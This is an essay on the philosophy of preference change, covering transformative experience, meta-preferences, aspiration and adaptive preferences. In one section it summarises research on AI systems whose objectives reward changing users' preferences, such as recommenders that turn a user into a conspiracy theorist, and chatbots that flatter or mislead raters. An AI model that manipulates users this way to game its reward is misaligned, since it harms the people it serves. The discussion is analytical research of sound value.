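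A weighted average can therefore show which weights would justify a choice. This is useful to someone like Aneri, who can ask whether her future self deserves at least a quarter of the weight. But an average can't show that a change of values was reasonable, because a future self who loves dust gets a weight by the same procedure as one who loves water.

### Later preferences

People often decide by thinking about how they will feel afterwards. Someone who is unsure whether to go for a run may go because they expect to be glad they did. This reasoning seems sensible for a run, but Pettigrew gives examples in which the same reasoning goes wrong.

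One problem is that a person may be glad of their choice whatever they choose. Suppose you are choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. Whichever you read will absorb you so much that you will be glad you didn't read the other, but the bleak one will leave you miserable and the cheerful one will lift your spirits. If you have no preference now, you should read the cheerful one. Being glad of your choice only shows how the person you become after reading one book compares the two. The more relevant comparison is between how you would rate the bleak book after reading it and how you would rate the cheerful book after reading that one instead.

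A person may also regret whatever they do. Cheragh has an idea for a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. If she must choose something that her later self will endorse, she has no acceptable option.

The most serious problem is that whoever changes a person's preferences can also produce the approval that is supposed to justify the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better decisions, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people are happy with it by their own judgement. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child they firmly don't want. They come to love the child and, when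 they learn of the government's methods, are glad it used them. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, but it hardly seems to respect the person's autonomy. Paul and Sunstein raised this concern themselves, and Pettigrew summarises their point in a later paper by saying that the person approves of the nudge only because it changed their values.

When someone's preferences change, their later approval of the change counts for something, but how much depends on what caused the approval. If approval were enough, the best way to make someone's life a success might be to lower their standards. A contented person could have been manipulated, or could have talked themselves out of wanting what they couldn't have, like the fox with the sour grapes. But many parents who didn't expect to enjoy having children are glad they had them, and it would be strange to dismiss their opinion because parenthood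 changed them.

### When someone else can change your preferences

These problems become more pressing when one agent acts on behalf of another and can influence what the other wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Engineers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, which scores each action and its result. Carroll and colleagues let this function depend on the state of the person the system serves, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, so the same action can score differently before and after the change.

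They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best according to all of them, the system can follow it without deciding which function has authority. Otherwise, someone has to choose between the functions or combine them.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. The system should never show him any if it goes by his original preferences, even if he becomes a believer, and should always show them if it goes by his later preferences, even if he stops believing.

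Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The system is working as specified, since Bob is satisfied at every step but the first. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective much like this one.

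Using Bob's initial preferences gives the right result if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever has doubts. Using initial preferences can even lead a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into becoming a poet, and will keep encouraging him once he hates it.

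Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious:

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in, or make the later person miserable |
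| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out helping them improve on these, and can still invite influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Those at the present step, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
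| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The final objective resembles a standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, the system can score well by flattering or misleading them. The myopic objective avoids slow manipulation but still rewards clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces trust later. A system that looked further ahead would avoid clickbait but could have an incentive to change the user in other ways.

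Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table themselves. It allows the system to influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one to which no alternative scores higher under one function without scoring lower under another. This would allow a tutor to change a student in ways that the student would welcome both before and after. But a single reward function that the person could have is enough to rule out a policy. Bob's reward function as a sceptic rules out showing him conspiracy theories. If he is already a believer, his reward function as a believer rules out any attempt to stop showing them that it scores below doing nothing.

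These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly how a person's preferences would change. Real systems would have to learn this, which makes their task harder. But people can help friends whose preferences are changing without having a general theory of how to do it, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

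A better formula may not be enough, because the right answer can depend on facts that the formula leaves out. Suppose the system gets Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and then loves. The scores could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, but many people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, and Spohn makes a similar one about the travel brochure and the souvenir sellers. The scores record how much Bob likes each result before and after he changes, but not whether he had good reason to change or wanted to become the kind of person who would like it.

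## Reasons and meta-preferences as grounds for change

If Bob grows to love running, he can probably say what he likes about it, and he may have wanted to become a runner in the first place. Either fact seems to count in favour of the change. On one view, a change of preference is rational if it results from something the agent would cite in its favour. Some theorists look for a reason in the options themselves, such as the fresh air a runner gets. Others look for a meta-preference, which is a preference for having some preferences over others.

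### Properties that motivate

In Dietrich and List's model, only some of an option's properties motivate the agent at any one time. After suffering from gallstones, for example, someone may start choosing food for its healthiness and stop caring how rich it tastes. The agent prefers the option whose set of motivating properties ranks higher in the weighing relation, a fixed ranking of sets of properties.

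Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the model with Paris, a student choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor but not much mathematics. Physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. Paris ranks having both properties first, then a great professor alone, then mathematics alone, then neither. Her preferences between the degrees depend on which properties motivate her:

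| What motivates Paris | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Professor only | Medicine first, physics and biology level |
| Mathematics only | Physics first, medicine and biology level |
| Neither | All three level |

When only mathematics motivates Paris, medicine has no property that matters to her, so she is indifferent between it and biology. If she stops caring about the professor and starts caring about the mathematics, she switches from medicine to physics and can give the mathematics as her reason. Her ranking of sets of properties stays the same.

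Dietrich and List show that a single ranking can account for all of an agent's preferences if two conditions hold. First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property starts to motivate the agent, the agent's preference between two options that both lack the property must not change. The result assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible, the state containing only the properties they share is also possible. Suppose Paris prefers medicine to biology when only professors motivate her, and mathematics then starts to motivate her too. She must still prefer medicine because neither degree has much mathematics, and a switch to biology would refute the model.

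To run this test, an observer needs some independent idea of what motivates Paris. Even a loose hypothesis limits the preferences she could have. If no more than three properties can motivate her at once, she can sort degrees into at most eight levels, because three properties have only eight combinations.

A motivating reason can be a bad one. Paris might choose physics because its prospectus is red, and the model would count redness as a motivating reason just as it would count mathematics. Dietrich and List therefore distinguish the properties that motivate an agent from those that ought to. A self-interest theory, for instance, allows only properties that affect the agent, while a utilitarian theory allows those that affect anyone's welfare. The model can express either theory but gives no grounds for choosing between them.

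### When the ranking itself changes

Now suppose that Paris dislikes mathematics. She ranks a great professor without mathematics first, then neither property, then both, and mathematics without a great professor last. Whichever properties motivate her, she will never strictly prefer physics to medicine. If only mathematics matters to her, she prefers medicine because it lacks mathematics, and if neither property matters, she is indifferent between the two. To become an ardent mathematician, she would need a new weighing relation.

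Strohmaier and Messerli object that the model doesn't allow this kind of change. They can't see what principle of rationality would force Paris always to weigh reasons the same way, and they doubt that any psychological law does. They also regard the weighing relation as a kind of preference. If so, her preferences between degrees are derived from it, and the model leaves out changes in fundamental preferences.

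A defender could say that Paris had a hidden liking for mathematics all along. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, considers a similar claim about children. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to think that only a powerful state can keep the peace. Saying that the child already held one of these values in latent form does not help predict which one will emerge. Ammann also argues that people must sometimes form new values, because no limited mind can start with a view on every situation it will meet.

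Hidden rankings would also make the model too permissive, because even the farmer who woke up loving dust may always have ranked a dusty yard above a clean one without being motivated by it.

### Choosing what counts

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, let the agent choose which attributes of its options count. They use "attribute" much as Dietrich and List use "property", and they also assume a fixed ranking, which they call the attribute ordering. At any time, the agent ranks options only by the attributes that are relevant to it. Between periods, it becomes aware of certain attributes, meaning that it can question them. It can make any of these relevant or irrelevant, but must leave the others as they are.

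Let mₜ be the set of relevant attributes in period t, and let aₜ be the attributes the agent becomes aware of before the next period. R(mₜ, aₜ) contains every set the agent can reach from mₜ by adopting or dropping attributes in aₜ. A sequence of changes is deliberate if a single meta-preference explains all of them:

mₜ₊₁ = the member of R(mₜ, aₜ) that the meta-preference ranks highest

If the agent becomes aware of two attributes, it can reach four sets, because it can count both, either one or neither. Without a limit on which sets it can reach, it would go straight to its favourite and never change again. An early draft by Boissonnet and colleagues gave a simpler definition that requires the agent to be aware of what triggered the change and to consider its new behaviour better than the old.

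Their main example is an employer who may count education, experience and gender. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Years of higher education | Years of experience | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | Woman |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | Man |
| Carl | 5 | 2 | Man |

In the first year, the employer counts only experience and ranks Ben first, Carl second and Ana last. The employer then realises that men in this market have more experience, which makes the criterion unfair to women. In the second year, the employer drops experience and counts gender, preferring Ana to both men. The employer later comes to see education as a fair criterion and, in the third year, counts only education, ranking Carl first, Ana second and Ben last.

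The employer has chosen someone different every year, but one meta-preference is consistent with all these choices. After the first year, the employer could have counted experience, gender, both or neither, and chose gender. After the second, the options were education, gender, both or neither, and the employer chose education. The employer's meta-preference must therefore rank education alone above gender alone, and gender alone above experience alone.

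If the employer goes back to counting only experience in the third year, and education never becomes relevant, no meta-preference fits the sequence. The employer switched from experience to gender when it could have kept experience, which implies that gender ranks higher, but then switched back when it could have kept gender, which implies the opposite. Boissonnet and colleagues rule out such sequences with a condition called Acyclicity. Once an agent has moved to a new set of attributes, any other set it uses later must also differ in some attribute that the first move left unchanged. An employer who has adopted education may therefore return to counting experience alongside it, but may never again count experience alone.

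Their other condition, Restricted Reversals, requires the agent to rank two options the same way whenever the same attributes are relevant to it. If only experience mattered to the employer in two years, the employer could not prefer more of it in one year and less in the other. Boissonnet and colleagues prove that an agent meets both conditions exactly when some attribute ordering, some meta-preference and some sequence of awareness would produce its preferences.

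An observer can often find out which attributes are relevant by comparing candidates who differ in just one. If the employer prefers one of two candidates who differ only in gender, gender is relevant, even if the employer sincerely denies it. An observer using the model can therefore attribute a preference change to a reason the agent would never cite.

### What the conditions let through

Acyclicity applies only when there are at least three periods, so it never rules out a single change. A farmer who never cared about dust and wakes up loving it may have made dustiness relevant. This farmer meets both conditions, as does the farmer who came to love water. Boissonnet and colleagues give nudges and conformism as typical causes of non-deliberate changes, but someone whose preference changes once because of a nudge and never changes back also meets the conditions.

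The model is also too strict in some cases. An attribute either counts or doesn't, and the agent can't change how much it values a relevant attribute. For example, a farmer who already counted both grain and water might once have given up half a tonne of grain for a unit of water, but now be willing to give up two tonnes. This change violates Restricted Reversals unless something else, such as the beauty of a full reservoir, has also become relevant. Boissonnet and colleagues accept this restriction because almost any sequence of choices would fit a model in which tastes for attributes could change too.

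They reply that a correct list of attributes should make such changes of taste unnecessary. An employer who stops counting gender and later counts it again may be responding to an affirmative action policy. If the list includes the policy as an attribute, the employer has adopted a new combination of attributes rather than returned to an old one. As with descriptions of outcomes, the list rules something out only if researchers commit to it before they see the choices, as Boissonnet and colleagues advise.

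A stable meta-preference can also be bad. In one version of the model, people count whichever attributes make their best option look as good as possible. Suppose two voters judge candidates by strength of conviction and honesty. The first candidate scores 9 for conviction and −3 for honesty, and the second scores 4 and 3. At the start, the voters count neither attribute, so both candidates score zero.

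One voter watches a debate, starts to count conviction and supports the first candidate, who scores 9. This voter then hears that the candidate is corrupt. Counting honesty would lower the first candidate's score to 6 and give the second candidate 7. The voter ignores the corruption because the best available score would fall from 9 to 7. The other voter hears about the corruption first and starts to count honesty, which gives the second candidate a score of 3. After watching the debate, this voter also counts conviction and still supports the second candidate, by 7 to 6.

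The two voters started out identical and learned about the same attributes, but they now support different candidates. Both changed their preferences deliberately, in line with the same meta-preference. Yet the first voter ignores corruption only because it is unwelcome, which is not a good reason.

### Why the same experience changes one person and not another

People with the same preferences can also respond differently to the same experience. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine that Paris and another student, Doyle, both prefer medicine to physics and enrol in medicine. After both see a patient die, Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine. They learn nothing relevant from the death, because they already knew that patients die and had a good sense of how it would feel.

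Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Paris is more committed to her preference. Commitment is how well a preference withstands experience, which differs from its strength. A fickle lover wants one person intensely this week and another the next. Most people have a mild preference for $1,010 over $1,000, but only something like conversion to a religion of poverty would reverse it.

In their model, an experience suggests one or more new preferences and has a certain intensity. The agent's preferences change only if

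intensity of the experience ≥ smallest total commitment the agent would have to give up

In this case, the experience suggests preferring physics to medicine with an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6, so he changes his preference, while Paris's is 8, so she doesn't. When preferences change, the agent adopts the new ordering that overrides the least total commitment, which is a version of least change.

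An agent's other preferences can prevent a preference from changing. Suppose Doyle had ranked biology between medicine and physics, with a commitment of 3 to preferring medicine to biology and 2 to preferring biology to physics. To put physics above medicine, he would also have to give up at least one of these preferences. Moving physics to the top would break the smallest total commitment, 6 plus 2. That total of 8 is more than 7, so he would stay in medicine.

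The calculation requires a common scale for commitment and intensity, and comparing Doyle with Paris requires using the same scale for both. Strohmaier and Messerli propose estimating intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and they suggest using surveys to measure both commitment and intensity. Commitment, like a hidden stock of skill or habit, explains a change only if it is measured independently of that change.

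Strohmaier and Messerli also present the inequality as a norm. Someone who changes degree because of a paper cut will never graduate, so a rational agent should ignore trivial experiences. This is sensible, but an experience's intensity is a poor guide to whether it gives someone a good reason to change. Doyle might realise during a quiet conversation that he is in medicine only to please his parents, while a frightening initiation ceremony might give him no reason to change anything. Strohmaier and Messerli leave open how arguments might affect commitment, but they mention that a convincing argument against lying could make someone more committed to honesty.

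### What justifies the meta-preference?

If a meta-preference is to justify a change in preference, one can ask what justifies the meta-preference, and a further ranking of meta-preferences would raise the same question. Boissonnet and colleagues assume a fixed meta-preference, and Dietrich and List assume a fixed weighing relation. Keeping these rankings fixed makes the models testable, but neither model gives a reason for the ranking itself.

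One response is that some attitudes need no further endorsement because they make up the person's own point of view. Strohmaier and Messerli report that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this role to caring. He thought ordinary desires were too fleeting for this, but that someone who cares about a thing is disposed to act on it over time and is frustrated when they fail. Strohmaier and Messerli note that their own idea of commitment is similar. They do not equate commitment with wanting to have a preference. An addict, for example, can have a very robust preference that they would love to lose.

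Justification may stop at what a person cares about, but other people can change what that is. Suppose a recruit has always judged people by their kindness. A cult teaches the recruit to judge them only by obedience to its leader, and to approve of judging them this way. The recruit now cares about obedience and has a meta-preference that favours it. By itself, this change passes Boissonnet and colleagues' test. If the recruit later escapes and goes back to judging people by kindness alone, the sequence fails because it ends where it began and nothing else has become relevant. The failure correctly indicates that not every change was deliberate, but it doesn't show whether the indoctrination or the escape was at fault.

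A more general meta-preference is no better as a reason for change. Paul has suggested that someone could rationally choose a transformative experience if they had a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, objects that this reason is too indiscriminate, because it supports having a child and emigrating equally well, and would also support coming to love dust.

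Callard adapts an argument from Galen Strawson into a dilemma for anyone who tries to acquire a new value. If the change follows from values the person already has, the value isn't really new. If it doesn't, their existing values aren't guiding their behaviour, and the change seems to be something that happens to them rather than something they do.

### Learning to value something new

Callard thinks people escape this dilemma all the time. She contrasts two changes in her own life. The first, which she calls self-cultivation, was giving up vegetarianism on a visit to relatives in Hungary, because refusing their food conflicted with being a good guest. She already valued hospitality, so she could see exactly what she would gain. The second, which she calls aspiration, began when she started a doctorate in classics. The only reason she could have given then was that she wanted something like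 "a fulfilling life". To discover why the texts were worth caring about, she translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin.

Callard argues that a liberal education makes little sense without aspiration. If students were passive, their teachers would have to decide what a good life was for them, as parents do for small children. If students were informed consumers, they would already understand the value of what they had come to learn.

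An aspirant acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a reason to pursue something whose value one can't yet fully appreciate. Katsafanas (2019) explains the idea in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* with two students in a music class. Both want good grades, but one would reject any way of getting them that did not also help her appreciate music. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Her reason for listening reflects both what appeals to her now and the person she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that a person can't arrive at such reasons by reasoning from their current desires.

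Katsafanas doubts that a special kind of reason is needed. He once hated running, though he liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind. He made himself run, it became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he came to love running for its own sake. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and the balance of those reasons gradually shifted. Katsafanas accepts that the music student can't fully explain what she is after, but notes that people rarely understand their goals completely. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, objects that the aspirants she describes respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them.

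Katsafanas's explanation seems enough for many cases, and it makes the regress less worrying. If a person has sufficient reason for each step when they take it, no single ranking has to stay fixed and justify the whole process. For example, Bob could start running for his health, continue for companionship, and end up loving it.

A recruit could join a cult for companionship, stay because their friends are there and end up loving obedience. They may have had a reason for each step at the time. They may also have been an aspirant, working hard with the help of mentors towards a value they only partly understood. Callard can exclude this case only by judging that obedience to the leader is not worth learning to value. In her essay, she assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. Aspiration therefore explains how someone can work towards a new value, but we can't use it to tell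 whether that value is good.

### How the change came about

Ammann treats aspiration as a rational way to develop values, and proposes that the legitimacy of a change in values depends on the process rather than the resulting value. A change is more legitimate the more the person determines it for themselves and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects they are missing something in jazz and spends weeks listening to it can give up at any time, unlike someone whose cult uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make them love it. A person who comes to love jazz because a recommendation system kept showing them jazz videos falls in between. They didn't choose the process, and the system may have made it harder to stop, but nobody forced them to watch.

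This partly answers the worry about indoctrination, because the cult can make the recruit approve of the result but can't alter how it came about. The approach also suggests a standard for recommendation systems like the one that showed Bob conspiracy theories. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that locked in Bob's initial preferences could prevent legitimate changes.

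It can be hard to assess whether someone is able to stop a change in their preferences. Once the cult recruit loves obedience, they may never want to leave, even if they are free to. An observer would have to ask what the recruit could have done earlier, while they still had doubts, and whether the cult hid what it was doing. Some changes that seem acceptable are also hard to stop. A new parent cannot easily stop being a parent after a month, although they may come to love the child for excellent reasons. In such cases, it seems to matter more that the person entered the process freely and knew roughly what it involved. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that needs further testing, particularly on parenting and education.

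The farmer who woke up loving dust had no chance to influence the change. The farmer who came to love water didn't set out to change either, but had a year to notice what was happening, talk it over and perhaps spend less time staring at the cracked ground. By this standard, the second change is more legitimate than the first. But coming to love dust over a year, with the same opportunities to resist, would be just as legitimate as coming to love water.

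## Adapting preferences to what is available

A farmer who can no longer fill an ornamental pond because of a drought may gradually stop wanting one. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, used the fable to raise a problem for anyone who judges an outcome by how well it satisfies people's preferences. By that standard, locking the grapes away does the fox no harm, even though it stopped wanting them only because it thought they were out of reach.

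Elster calls a preference adaptive if the agent's feasible set, the options actually open to it, has shaped the preference in this way.

### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster objects to how the fox's preference changes. The constraint causes the change, and the fox neither notices nor chooses it. Wanting many things you can't have is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves the tension. Elster contrasts this with character planning, which the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. A person who plans their character sees that they are frustrated, understands why, and deliberately tries to want different things.

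Suppose you have missed a promotion. If you tell yourself that your bosses fear your ability, you are distorting your beliefs, which Elster calls wishful thinking. If you come to feel that the top job was never worth having, that may be sour grapes. If you rearrange your life to enjoy the leisure that your present job allows, you are planning your character.

Adaptation and planning can also have different results. Adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving people wanting less than they could get, while a planner can aim for the right level. Adaptation also tends to make people value unavailable options less, whereas planning tends to make them value available ones more. Someone in an imperfect marriage, for example, can dwell on the faults of the people who turned them down or learn to appreciate the person who accepted them. These are only tendencies, and Elster thinks we generally have to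 look at the process to tell the two apart.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. Moving back to the country will by itself restore the old preference if the labourer has only got used to the city, but not if the labourer has learned what city life offers. Elster accepts that this test isn't conclusive, because addictions can also survive a return to the old situation, and people can lose what they have learned.

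Elster tentatively adds a condition that compares preferences without looking at the process. Let P₁ be an agent's strict preferences when its feasible set is S₁, and P₂ its strict preferences when the set is S₂. Then there should be no options x and y such that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A change in what is available can rationally create or break a tie, but not reverse a strict preference. When the fox gives up on the grapes, it shouldn't also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries.

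In one of Elster's examples, a free civilian ranks being free above being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner above being a guard. Once inside the camp, this person comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. The preference between prisoner and guard has reversed, so the change fails the condition. Elster would see "a truly Stoic mastery of self" if the prisoner had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard.

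This condition doesn't quite match Elster's account of the process. A fox that becomes indifferent to grapes without noticing would meet the condition, even though the constraint caused the change and the fox didn't choose it. A person who deliberately trained themselves to prefer a quiet job to a prestigious one would violate the condition.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three contrasts between sour grapes and character planning in Elster's work and argues that none of them separates the two. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but planning also has causes. He says that adaptation happens without the agent's awareness, but so does getting hungry, and that doesn't make eating suspect. Finally, Elster says that drives shape adaptive preferences while meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn replies with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who has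 learned to want to be obedient. This meta-preference leads her, without her noticing, to suppress her wish not to wash the dishes.

Colburn proposes that the fault lies in covert influence, where the agent can hold the preference only while unaware of what explains it. The fox can't think "I dislike these grapes because I can't reach them" and go on disliking them. A planner knows why their preferences changed, and this knowledge doesn't undermine the preferences. Hunger isn't covert in this sense either, because learning what causes it doesn't make it go away. Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn's argument doesn't establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Still, a preference that would disappear if the agent understood its cause is a poor basis for a long-term plan, since the agent might discover the cause at any time.

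### One student and three tests

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, judges an adaptive preference by whether it is coherent with the person's other preferences now, rather than by how it arose. He argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. Colburn reports that Bovens thinks a person with sour grapes changes their ranking of particular things without reconsidering what makes such things desirable. A fox that still thinks ripe, sweet grapes are the best food, but ranks this ripe, sweet bunch below a turnip, has a preference that its own reasons don't support. Someone who plans their character can change their reasons as well as their ranking.

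Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey quotes Bruckner's test, which counts an adaptive preference as rational if the agent would endorse it after examining it. On this view, how a person acquired a preference matters less than whether they could keep it after examining it. Breakey illustrates the point with Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. As an adult, free of her parents, Amy loves the game for the exercise and the competition, and taking it away would harm her.

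*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) describes an example from the philosopher David Enoch in which the tests give different results. A teenager likes philosophy but likes music more, and longs to be a great composer. She learns that she lacks the talent for composing but could become a very good philosopher, and she comes to prefer philosophy.

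We first have to be sure that her preference has changed. She may always have preferred being a good philosopher to being a bad composer, in which case she has only learned which options she has. Pettigrew makes the same point about a gay man in a religious community that would expel him for having a relationship with a man. If he merely prefers a relationship with a woman and a place in the community to a relationship with a man and exile, he has taken the community's response into account without changing which relationship he prefers in itself. His preference is adaptive only if he comes to prefer relationships with women whatever the community would do. The student's preference has changed in the relevant sense only if she would now choose philosophy even if she had the talent for both.

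Suppose that she would. The story leaves open how the change came about and what else changed with it, and the three tests give different verdicts depending on how we fill in those details:

| How the student changed | Elster's process test | Bovens's coherence test | Bruckner's endorsement test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't notice it happening. She now values argument above beauty in everything she reads, and would endorse the change. | Fails | Passes | Passes |
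| She didn't notice it happening. She still thinks beauty matters more than argument, but would be glad to want something she can achieve. | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| She planned it, and now values argument above beauty. On reflection, she would reject the change as giving up too soon. | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Bovens's test gives the most convincing result for the student who still puts beauty first. She might advise a friend with equal talent in both subjects to choose music, and couldn't explain why she wouldn't take the same advice. She may have good reason to be glad of her new preference, because it spares her frustration. But like the car salesman's reason for liking useless extras, this is a reason for having the preference rather than a point in favor of philosophy.

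Elster's test seems too strict for the student whose reasons have also changed. People notice few of the changes in their tastes. If she learns that the change began with her lack of talent and still finds argument more worthwhile, it is hard to see what she has done wrong. However, passing Bovens's test is a modest achievement, since the farmer who came to love dust overnight and sold the hose also has coherent preferences.

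Bruckner's test shares a weakness with every standard that relies on approval: whatever changed the preference can also change the approval. Pettigrew describes how this could happen in stages. The man in the religious community first comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer having that preference, and so on. He would endorse his preference at every level, which Pettigrew, following Enoch, regards as a possible sign of very deep oppression.

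Enoch therefore holds that an action is not autonomous if it rests on an adaptive preference that oppression or injustice produced. On this view, a woman in a patriarchal society would not be acting autonomously if she acted on a preference to go hungry so that her husband and children can eat more than they need. The student can still act autonomously on her preference, because nobody wronged her by giving her little musical talent.

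Pettigrew has two objections to Enoch's criterion. First, he imagines a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency and reluctantly joins a group of activists because he can't overcome homophobia alone. Over the years, the man comes to value working together, and would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference by removing the alternative, but the preference seems perfectly autonomous. Second, the criterion may be circular. Whether a society is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies its members' preferences, and only some of those preferences should count. But Enoch uses oppression to decide which ones.

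*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) questions the focus on adaptation, arguing that something else troubles us about such cases and that other moral principles explain it better. This view fits the woman who goes hungry, because her preference would be worrying even if it had nothing to do with her options. It fits the fox less well, because there is nothing wrong with disliking grapes, and the only odd thing is why the fox dislikes them.

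### Whether being unavailable is a reason

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that the fox's inability to reach the grapes is not a good reason to think less of them. It extends the argument to how much weight we give to different features of our options. Suppose you are choosing between an efficient car and one with an elegant interior, and you put more weight on efficiency because you have a long commute. You then learn that the efficient car is no longer for sale. You should buy the other one, but you have no reason to start caring more about interiors, because your commute is as long as before.

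This verdict is right if the weight is the rate at which you would trade efficiency for elegance, rather than a scaling constant, which should change with the range. A commuter who let the trade-off rate change would make a mistake when the next efficient car came on the market.

Breakey defends a kind of adaptation that needn't involve this mistake. He calls it Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person who finds that a desire is unlikely to be fulfilled and makes them unhappy stops having it, without concluding that its object is worthless. In sour grapes, as Breakey uses the term, the fox also comes to believe, without evidence, that the grapes would be no good to anyone. Breakey also describes how people work up a distaste for what they can't have and dwell on its defects. This would explain why such preferences overshoot and why they reverse so quickly when the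 object becomes available, since the desire was there all along.

Breakey argues that scaling back unattainable wants spares people disappointment and the anxiety of wanting something they can't control. It also leaves them more time and energy for things they can get. The failure of a desire may also prompt people to think about what is worth wanting. Breakey argues that scaling back need not lead to a small life, because people can still pursue difficult goals and find value in the pursuit.

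Unlike Elster, Breakey doesn't require the process to be fully deliberate. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells themselves to make the best of things, is shaping their wants to some degree. This seems a sensible correction to a sharp division between drives and plans. But Breakey also includes people whose desire fades without conscious thought, and his argument from autonomy is much weaker for them.

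Breakey's arguments and the car example are compatible if we distinguish wanting something from judging it to be good. Someone can stop longing to compose while still thinking that composing is splendid, and without changing their exchange rates in any choice they might really face. On the definition used here, though, a preference takes everything into account. If this person would turn down a gift of musical genius because they no longer longed for it, their preference has changed, and the fact that genius was once unavailable doesn't justify the refusal.

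### Satisfaction that rises because wants fall

Suppose someone has ten equally important wants and has satisfied four of them. If they lose five of the unsatisfied wants, the share they have satisfied doubles from 40% to 80%, though nothing else in their life has improved. A measure of welfare based only on the share of preferences satisfied can't distinguish this from getting more of what they wanted.

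In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that changing people's wants is sometimes the right way to help them. If your daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, you might encourage her to take up painting. But Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates strong preferences for whatever is already the case. Everyone connected to it would be perfectly satisfied, so if satisfaction were all that mattered, we would have a duty to connect everybody.

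People would prefer not to have their preferences changed, but this objection doesn't help because the machine could change that preference first. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences where possible and change them only where it isn't. The rule has plausible results, but Zinke doubts that anyone who cares only about satisfaction could justify it. The natural justifications appeal to autonomy or to people's authorship of their own preferences.

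Elster raises the opposite problem, in which welfare seems to fall because wants rise. He considers whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the people of Britain, on the assumption that it made their wants grow faster than their means. The following numbers fit his description:

| | Before industry | Some industry | More industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility by pre-industrial preferences | 10 | 8 | 7 |
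| Utility by industrial preferences | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Before industry arrives, people think they live in the best of the three worlds. Once it has arrived, they would hate to go back, but they are frustrated because they can imagine more, and their satisfaction has fallen from 10 to 6. If we can only use rankings, the preferences from before and after industry favour different answers, and we have no way to decide between them. If we can compare levels of satisfaction, we should recommend the world before industry, because people were more satisfied then.

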